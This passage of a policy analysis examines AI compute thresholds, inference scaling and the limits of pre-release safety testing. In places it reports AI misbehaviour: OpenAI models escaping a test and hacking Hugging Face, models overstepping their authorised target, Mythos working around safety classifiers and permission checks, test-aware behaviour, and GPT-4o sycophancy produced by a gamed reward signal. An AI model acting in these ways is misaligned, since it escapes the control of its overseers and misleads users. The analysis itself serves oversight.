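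This is a sensible way to decide which models need attention, because a capable model can do more damage if its safeguards fail. It also means that an alignment method can't take a model out of the systemic-risk class, however well it works. A model below the threshold may still flatter users or give them dangerous medical advice.

The duties themselves deal with model behaviour. California, for example, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading the control of its developer or user. This is separate from whether a later change in how the company serves the model triggers new duties.

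### Routes that don't depend on compute

The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include benchmark results, the tools the model can use and the number of users.

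Annex XIII could therefore cover the model trained with 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it matched the most advanced models when given enough inference compute. But the Commission would first have to notice that it did, and the provider's extra duties would begin only when the provider learned of the Commission's decision. The Commission can also adjust the thresholds or add benchmarks through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation.

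The state laws have no such route, so a model below 10²⁶ operations falls outside their definition of a frontier model, however capable it is. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that new legislation may then be needed. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can only advise, so changing the threshold would take a new law.

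## Whether inference can stand in for training compute

A training-compute threshold picks out the right models only if training compute is a good guide to what a model can do. If a company can make up for a smaller training run by using more computation on each answer, a model below the threshold could match one above it, and its developer would have none of the extra duties.

### Ord's argument

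Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, set out this worry in the essay that Forethought published in February 2025. He started from earlier estimates that ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. From these he took a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

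Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Those four orders of magnitude of inference count as 2.8 orders of magnitude of pre-training, so the model performs like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the 10²⁷ in Ord's example. That is well above California's threshold, even though the model's actual training compute is only a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

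Ord expected people to substitute inference compute for training compute first on a small number of important tasks, where even 100,000 times the usual compute might be affordable. He says current rules regulate dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses of them. A law could count inference compute as well, but whether it covered a model would then depend on how someone was using it.

He also raised the main objection, which is that many techniques stop improving at some point however much inference is added. A model at the level of GPT-4 might therefore waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference. He thought developers were raising these plateaus quickly, and gave the example of OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, which weakens the example because some of the gain may come from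 their training.

Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a revised version that the research organisation GovAI published in October, is more cautious. In February, Ord wrote of inference "breaking" the strategy of governing AI through compute thresholds. In the revision, he wrote that inference would "complicate" this strategy. He added that governments need not abandon thresholds, because models with large training runs also benefit from inference and are still likely to be the most capable.

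How reassuring this is depends on the threshold's purpose. If extra inference improves all models about equally, a threshold can still identify the most capable ones, but a threshold meant to mark dangerous abilities has to be lowered.

### The price of a smaller training run

Ord's estimates come partly from Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, who in 2023 studied five techniques for trading training compute against inference compute. Their rule of thumb, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats, is that each technique can reduce one kind of compute by about one order of magnitude if the other increases by somewhat more than one. For example, drawing more samples from AlphaCode, a model that writes programs, could reduce training compute by one order of magnitude while increasing inference compute by 1.5.

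Combining techniques could probably save two or three orders of magnitude of compute, but rarely more, because many techniques work in similar ways. Training and inference compute can be traded for each other only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*.

Villalobos and Atkinson made an exception for tasks where failed attempts do no harm and software can recognise a success with little compute, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. For those tasks, a million times more inference compute could replace a thousand times more training compute. Best-of-n sampling with a perfect scorer works on the same principle.

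*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested Ord's argument against public benchmark results. The analysis came out of a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla matched benchmark runs with estimates of each model's training compute, grouped the runs by the number of tokens they used, and averaged the ten highest scores in each group. The main tests covered science questions, competition mathematics, very hard expert questions and reasoning over long documents.

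Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

The table compares the estimates. The last column assumes that the same rate holds over three orders of magnitude, which the plateaus make doubtful.

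| Estimate | Extra inference to replace 10 times more training | To replace 1,000 times more training |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 10 to 100 times | 1,000 to 1 million times |
| Ord's rule of thumb | 27 times | 19,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 25 times | 16,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the GPQA figures | 14 times | 3,000 times |

The corrected figure is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, but it makes the trade cheaper than the stated one does.

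The increase in inference may be even smaller in FLOP than in tokens, because a model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters and so uses less compute per token. Under the standard rule for efficient training, ten times more training compute means about 3.2 times more parameters. The smaller model would then need 14 times as many tokens but only about 4.5 times as many FLOP. Real models don't always follow this rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. With that ratio, the smaller model would need about ten times as many FLOP.

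### Plateaus and differences between tasks

Among models from every half-year period, scores levelled off or fell beyond some number of tokens. This supports Ord's caveat, but it doesn't prove that any one model would stop improving with more tokens. The runs come from many different models, and a weak model that rambles will use many tokens and still score badly. Scores also can't exceed 100%, which could contribute to the plateau.

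How well inference compute can replace training compute also varies between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared the two gpt-oss models at different levels of reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher on every test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the harder tests.

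Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference substitutes for training best on hard, long tasks, but the gpt-oss comparison suggests the opposite. If the larger model gains more from each extra token, the smaller one falls further behind as both reason for longer. Extra inference may help a great deal on hard tasks without closing the gap between the two models.

Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and their scores generally peaked at a higher number of tokens. The long-document test was the main exception. The gain from each additional token showed no consistent trend. A regulator could therefore expect scores to plateau for the models available at any given time, but could not expect the plateau to stay in the same place as new models appear.

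The analysis leaves out repeated sampling with a filter, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings, so its evidence against very large substitution is mostly about longer reasoning. Ord's original worry is still serious for tasks with an exact check, such as finding a working exploit for a software flaw.

### Who would make the trade

A popular service has little reason to replace training with inference. Consider again the model with 100 billion active parameters that answers a billion queries a day, and suppose the company wants the performance that ten times more training would give. It has two options:

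- **More inference.** Using 14 times as many tokens per answer adds about 9.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year.
- **More training.** A larger training run adds 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP once. If the new model has 3.2 times as many parameters, answering queries takes another 1.6 × 10²⁶ a year.

More training is about four times cheaper in the first year, and the advantage grows after that.

Someone with only 10,000 questions would save compute by using more inference instead of training the larger model. Answering them all with 14 times the usual tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute for the larger training run. Ord makes the related point that inference scaling increases the number of models worth stealing, because a thief who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon doesn't need to serve millions of users.

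Cost is also a weak barrier in the long run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues, in reply to Ord, that although users pay for inference on every request, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly.

### A loop inside training

Ord's second argument concerns inference that a developer uses while training. He takes the idea from AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained to play the board game Go:

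1. The model plays against itself, using a search that calls it thousands of times to look ahead. It plays much better with the search than without it.
2. The developers train the model to predict the moves that the search chose, so that it plays better without searching.
3. They add the search to the improved model and repeat.

AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,160 rounds in 40 days. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, the best humans are in the low 3,000s. The final model reached 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

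A language model could in principle do the same by reasoning at length and then learning to give the resulting answers directly. Ord thought this might not work, because the gains might stop early, or each round might need a larger model or years of engineering. In October 2025 he added that nobody had yet seen a lab succeed with it for language models, which "should give pause".

Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a loop are in place. Models have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the most efficient size for their training compute, so their output is cheaper to generate. The cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks has fallen about 73-fold a year, though estimates range from 27-fold to 32,000-fold depending on how the data are averaged. Cheap output is also useful for serving ordinary users, so this is only weak evidence that developers are running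 the loop.

Unlike inference at deployment, the compute a loop uses to generate private training data counts toward the EU's total, though that total can stay small. In the earlier example, one round of distilling best-of-16 took 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Repeating it 1,160 times would raise the model's total from 9.0 × 10²⁴ to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but only about an eighth of the states' threshold. A loop that taught a model new abilities would probably need more compute per round.

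### Frontier models below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, some of them considerably less. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than to more compute alone.

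The figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, according to backslashN's Shortform (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶.

This is a more direct problem than anything in Ord's argument for the state laws, which cover only models above that figure. Sara Hooker had warned in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and Anthropic's figures are a clear example.

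McCandlish also blamed the threshold for the failure of California's SB 53 to cover a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The threshold may not be the only reason, since SB 53 is narrower than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

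### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other companies. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so more of its models would fall between the two figures.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, opposes the lower figure of 10²⁵ FLOP. In October, he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic contained some ideas that could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the end of November, he argued that smaller developers would struggle more with the costs than well-funded ones. He also said the figure was about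 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

McCandlish's disclosure weakens the second point. If some frontier models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, their training compute was less than ten times the proposed threshold, not 100 times.

The objection about cost is stronger, though it applies more to the future than to the present. On the chips in the earlier hardware example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. If a chip-hour costs $2, the final run alone costs $14 million, which few small companies would spend today. More small companies will be able to afford such a run as chips get cheaper. A revenue test like California's $500 million would protect small developers more directly than a higher compute threshold, but a small company with a very capable model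 would escape the heaviest duties.

McCandlish's figures are also evidence against Erben and colleagues' recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶, because a threshold that high would now miss some of the most advanced models.

### Inference or training efficiency

Extra inference and better training methods both let a model below a training-compute threshold perform like one above it. For widely used models, better training methods seem to contribute more. They improve performance on many tasks without making each answer more expensive, whereas extra inference costs money on every request and helps more with some tasks than others.

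Gains in training efficiency also accumulate. Nesov guesses that the methods new in 2026 were worth about a threefold increase in training compute. If every year brought a similar gain, a model trained at a fixed compute threshold would be equivalent to one trained by the original methods with nine times the compute after two years and 81 times after four. Inference gives a gain of perhaps one to three orders of magnitude at any one time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how developers with far less compute, such as DeepSeek, have stayed close to the leaders by using their compute more efficiently.

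The two causes are hard to separate completely, because training teaches a model to use inference. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training, does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of Anthropic's figures, in which a lower loss means better prediction and a higher index means greater capability.

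| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. Reinforcement learning taught o1 to reason at length, and it spends more tokens on each answer. How much of the gain came from the reinforcement learning and how much from the extra tokens can't be determined from these figures.

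Inference may also account for some of the progress in training methods. McCandlish expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress without much larger training runs. Those systems use inference compute, and it isn't clear that any law would count it towards the model that benefits.

### What this means for alignment

All of this evidence is about capability. Nobody has measured how much extra inference a model needs to behave as well as one trained with ten times the compute. The question may not have an answer, since more training compute doesn't reliably make a model better aligned.

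The exchange rates above therefore don't measure how far inference can improve behaviour. In the experiments on reasoning effort, the benefit depended on the kind of request. McDonald and colleagues found that extra inference helped most after adversarial training. This is the nearest parallel to the capability results, but it concerns the kind of training rather than the amount of compute it used.

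The evidence bears on alignment indirectly. If someone can make a model below the threshold more capable, its failures become more dangerous even if they are no more frequent. A 99% refusal rate may be acceptable if the model's instructions for a weapon are useless, but not if they work.

Ord's loop could also widen the gap between capability and alignment. Paul Christiano described a version of it in 2017 as part of his work on AI safety, so it doesn't inherently make models more dangerous. AlphaGo Zero could learn from its own games because the rules of Go determine who won, and mathematics and programming have similar checks. Honesty and harmlessness usually don't, so a developer would have to rely on a reward model, and each round could train the reward model's mistakes further into the weights. The loop might then make a model much better at mathematics but only make it seem more honest.

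## What a test before release measures

Training compute determines which models a law covers. Developers and outside testers evaluate a particular model before release to find out what it can do and how it behaves. They have to run the weights in some deployment configuration, so the results describe the weights and that configuration together.

Tests of dangerous ability underestimate what a model can do if the tester allows too little inference compute. A model that fails to break into a computer network with 2 million tokens might succeed with 50 million, and an attacker can pay for the extra tokens. Tests of behaviour can overestimate a product's safety if the tester uses more safeguards, selection or reasoning than customers will get.

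In the earlier example, a company has a perfect scorer and a model that gives bad answers to some prompts. If the company tests best-of-4 sampling on 3,000 prompts, it will find about 30 bad outputs, a rate of 1%. If it later turns selection off to save money, the rate rises to 10.9%, about eleven times as high. The original result was correct, but only for best-of-4. Because best-of-4 already draws four answers to every prompt, the testers could have measured the higher rate with little extra work by grading the discarded answers too.

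To find the limit of a model's ability, testers need plenty of inference compute and no safeguards. Finding the worst behaviour that customers will meet requires a separate test, using the least safe configuration the company plans to offer. Testers may have to try several configurations to identify it, since longer reasoning makes some models safer and others less safe.

### How ability changes with the token budget

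The clearest evidence comes from hacking tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports tests that allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of the tasks went unsolved at a limit of 10 million tokens but were solved at 50 million. Each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and newer models gained more than older ones.

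AISI's *More compute, more capability* later expressed the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on narrow hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the lower limit. At that pace a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so a tester who stops at 2.5 million tokens underestimates the model by roughly a year of progress.

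The error is larger for longer tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One of its tests, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Testers who set the limit at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it.

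Outside hacking, the effect of a larger inference budget varies a great deal. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five other benchmarks, with ten attempts at every task. The models could submit any number of answers, and in half the attempts they were told whether each answer was correct. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget exceeded the usual one.

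| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

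The two programming benchmarks gained little because testers already give them large budgets. AISI puts the gain on these benchmarks at about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely moved even with 600 times the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit.

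The mathematics result is rough because it rests on only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues also scored generously, counting an attempt as a success if any submitted answer was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. This scoring is a fair measure of danger when an attacker can recognise a working exploit, but it overstates what an ordinary user would get from a model's final answer.

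All ten models in AISI's main set of hacking tasks were still improving even at 50 million tokens, and all six models on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. These scores are therefore only lower bounds on what the models can do.

### Safety scores for the same weights

AI developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 directly compares two configurations. Anthropic sent harmful requests in seven languages both to the bare model, through the developer interface, and to the consumer site claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. The table shows how often the response did not help with the harm.

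| Model | Developer interface, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses about eleven times as often without the system prompt (5.33%) as with it (0.47%). It was the worst of the four models without a system prompt but practically tied for best on claude.ai, so a customer choosing the safest model could reach opposite conclusions about it depending on which column they read.

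The 5.33% probably overstates the serious harm. Anthropic grades these tests strictly, and many failing responses discouraged drug use but included practical details. The system prompt also slightly increased refusals of harmless requests, from 0% to 0.34%.

Anthropic ran both sets of tests without the real-time classifiers and monitoring that it uses in production. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it did the same when it tested how that model behaves as an agent. This avoids giving the model credit for safeguards that might change or fail, but the results don't measure the whole product, which should be safer.

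Reasoning settings are harder to follow because, in the harmful-request tests, Anthropic combines the results with reasoning on and off into one figure for any model that offers both. If a model responded safely 99% of the time with reasoning and 93% without, an equal mix would give 96%. A customer who always turned reasoning off would then face a 7% failure rate, not the reported 4%. Fable 5.1 always reasons, so combining the results doesn't affect its score, but it could affect the comparison with other models.

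Anthropic also applies results from one configuration to another. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity and is open only to approved users. When it released version 5, Anthropic tested Mythos for deception and cooperation with misuse, and inferred that Fable's alignment would be similar because they share a model. That is reasonable for a trait like deception, which Fable's extra safeguards don't target. The claude.ai results show that the same inference would be risky for harmful requests in general.

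OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which prompted the company to build a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison doesn't specify whether Astra was also tested without them. If Astra had safeguards, some of the improvement could come from them rather than the model.

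A test can also differ from real use because the model recognises it as a test. For its Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during an automated audit of its behaviour. In 43% of the conversations, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no estimate of whether this makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the audit's results for this effect.

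Sometimes even the weights of the tested model differ from those of the released one. The research group METR (2026) used an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 to assess its ability to do AI research. METR's observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release on 9 November. METR had access to later internal information for a broader report on Anthropic, but its summary for the system card describes the early snapshot.

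### Failures too rare for the test set

A test can use exactly the right weights and configuration and still miss failures because it is too small. If a model fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance of seeing at least one failure in m test prompts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

and the expected number of failures in N real requests is N × p. The table compares a test of 3,000 prompts with the earlier service that handles a billion queries a day, assuming that the test prompts resemble the real ones.

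| Failure rate | Chance that the test finds one | Failures per day in service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0003% | 1 |

After 3,000 prompts without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000. The tester would need about 3 million such prompts to lower that limit to one in a million.

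Selection can hide a failure from any realistic test. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is harmful, independently of the others, and the scorer always catches it. With best-of-4, a harmful answer gets through only if all four drafts are harmful, which happens once in a trillion requests. A service that handles a billion requests a day would produce one about every three years. If the company then turned selection off, users would get about a million harmful answers a day.

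Monitoring real use can reveal what a test misses. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A rate just under that limit would mean nearly 100,000 cases a day among a billion daily queries, although the rate in public use might differ because staff give the model different work.

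Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare failures from a small test. Their method uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single draw gives a harmful answer. If n real prompts have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A few unusually risky prompts often account for most of this, and a small test may not include any of them. The researchers therefore estimate how risky the worst prompts in a larger set would be:

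1. They measure the elicitation probability of every test prompt.
2. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is.
4. They extend the line to the number of prompts expected in service.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one in a million probability of producing a failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The base-10 exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. On the straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then produce a failure about once in 460 draws, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

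Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and the forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

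The method has been accurate across increases of up to a thousandfold, but going from 3,000 prompts to a billion is an increase of more than 300,000-fold. It also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones, but users looking for weaknesses will try prompts unlike those in the test. Elicitation probabilities also depend on the system prompt, the temperature and the reasoning effort, so a forecast for one configuration may be wrong for another.

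OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related forecast, for which OpenAI simulated deployment on internal traffic from its coding tool Codex to predict misaligned behaviour. Realistic traffic makes the test prompts more representative, but a simulation still has to be very large to reveal a one-in-a-million failure.

### "The Inference Gap"

*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, connects these testing problems to regulation. Caparelli Piochi argues that current rules treat ability as fixed in training, although the same weights can produce very different results with different inference budgets. The paper identifies three gaps.

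The first, threshold decoupling, is essentially Ord's worry about training-compute thresholds. Caparelli Piochi's example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, around a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Another, reasoning opacity, is a problem for auditors because developers often hide a model's reasoning, and even visible reasoning may not reflect what determined the answer.

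The evaluation staleness gap most directly concerns testing. If a developer tests a model at a fixed inference budget and someone later runs it with a larger one, the original results are out of date even though the weights haven't changed. Caparelli Piochi proposes testing dangerous abilities at the highest budget available in deployment, and having developers declare the maximum reasoning budget for each call to the model.

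AISI's results strongly support the diagnosis, at least for hacking. But a user can apply more compute than the highest budget for a single call allows. Caparelli Piochi notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls for one task, each with long reasoning, and that tests of single calls miss behaviour that emerges when an agent combines calls with tools. A tester therefore needs a compute limit for the whole task, but there may be no natural maximum if users can keep paying for more calls.

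The paper overstates how much inference compute such agents use when it suggests that this can far exceed training compute. Suppose an agent makes 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each to a model with 100 billion active parameters. By the standard rule of two FLOP per active parameter per token, that takes 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a millionth of the compute used to train the model in the earlier example.

Testing only at the highest budget can also miss failures that occur at lower budgets. In Fu and colleagues' tests with long documents, gpt-oss-120b fulfilled far more harmful requests at low effort than at high effort. A tester who used only the highest setting would have missed most of the failures that customers would encounter on the lowest setting.

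### Larger budgets and safety margins

Evaluators can reply that they already deal with much of this. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports how results change with budget. It is also working out the budget above which a model solves no additional tasks. Anthropic reported Mythos 5.1's results on one test of writing software exploits under both a two-hour and a six-hour limit.

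Cost is not yet a serious obstacle for most of these tests. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's hacking attempts cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its main set would cost about $3,600 per model. Longer tasks will cost more. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens.

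The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) addresses the first error. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers should use state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning methods for bringing out a model's full ability, and keep the risk of underestimating that ability low. They should match the methods that realistic attackers could use, and test with the tools and scaffolding they expect the model to have in use. They should also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, partly because tests may not have brought out everything the model can do.

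The Code sets no fixed token budget, so developers must judge how much compute a realistic attacker could afford. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the Code.

It is difficult to say how large the safety margin should be without running the test at the larger token budget. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of the budget adds the same amount, that is about 5.4 points per doubling, so a tester could in principle stop at 4 million tokens and extrapolate. But with 355 attempts, the forecast for 50 million would be uncertain by about 11 points either way, even if all the attempts were independent. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. A developer whose danger threshold was 25% couldn't tell from a test that stopped at 4 million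 tokens whether the model had crossed it.

More compute also doesn't always bring out a model's best performance. Anthropic noted in a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a capability test, at high effort rather than maximum effort. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Mowshowitz criticizes biology tests in which the model wasted hours, plausibly in part because its effort was set too high. A skilled user would have noticed and tried again with better instructions, so the failures were weak evidence that the model lacked the ability.

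Trials with human experts have the same weakness. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in which teams using Mythos 5.2 reported significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these problems to particular products and tools, and not necessarily to the model. A better interface could therefore make the same weights more useful to a biologist, or to someone trying to build a weapon, without a larger token budget.

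## Changes made after release

A safety test covers one set of weights in one configuration. Once a model is on sale, several people can change the configuration without new training, and the developer can also replace the weights.

### Who controls the configuration

| Who | What they can change |
|---|---|
| The developer | Everything, including the default effort, system prompt, number of samples, scorer and filters |
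| A business that builds on the model | Its own system prompt, effort level, tools, scaffold and any extra sampling or filters |
| A user | The request and, in some products, the effort level |
| Anyone running open weights | Everything, including the weights |

A business that uses the model through the developer interface usually writes its own system prompt. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) notes that Anthropic publishes the prompts for its web and phone apps but none for its developer interface, presumably because the interface doesn't add one. The business so starts without claude.ai's safety instructions, and Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses about eleven times as often without them. Writing a prompt takes no training compute, so it can't bring the business to the one-third limit that would make it a provider under EU rules.

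Users have less control over how much a model reasons. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, could choose their effort level, but Pro subscribers using Cowork or the desktop app couldn't change the default. Claude Opus 4.6 also had adaptive thinking, in which the model sets the amount of reasoning for each task, so two requests at the same effort level could get very different amounts.

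Someone running open weights can leave out the developer's system prompt, scorer and filters. Only the safety training in the weights remains, and further training can weaken that too. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone stop using the old one.

### Six changes in three products

| Product | What changed | Weights or configuration | Dates | Time live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
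| ChatGPT | New version of GPT-4o | Weights | 24 to 29 April 2025 | About 5 days |
| Grok | System prompt | Configuration | 14 May 2025 | A few hours |
| Grok | Old instructions added by other code | Configuration | 7 to 8 July 2025 | 16 hours |
| Claude Code | Default effort lowered | Configuration | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
| Claude Code | Earlier reasoning deleted by a bug | Configuration | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
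| Claude Code | System prompt | Configuration | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 days |

The GPT-4o update led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had trained the model further with several changes at once, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the sycophancy looks like a result of overoptimization during training.

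The new version had done well in OpenAI's tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and went ahead. Monitoring and user feedback revealed the problem over the two days after the rollout. The fault was in the weights, but the quickest remedy was to change the system prompt, which OpenAI did that Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

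### Grok's instructions

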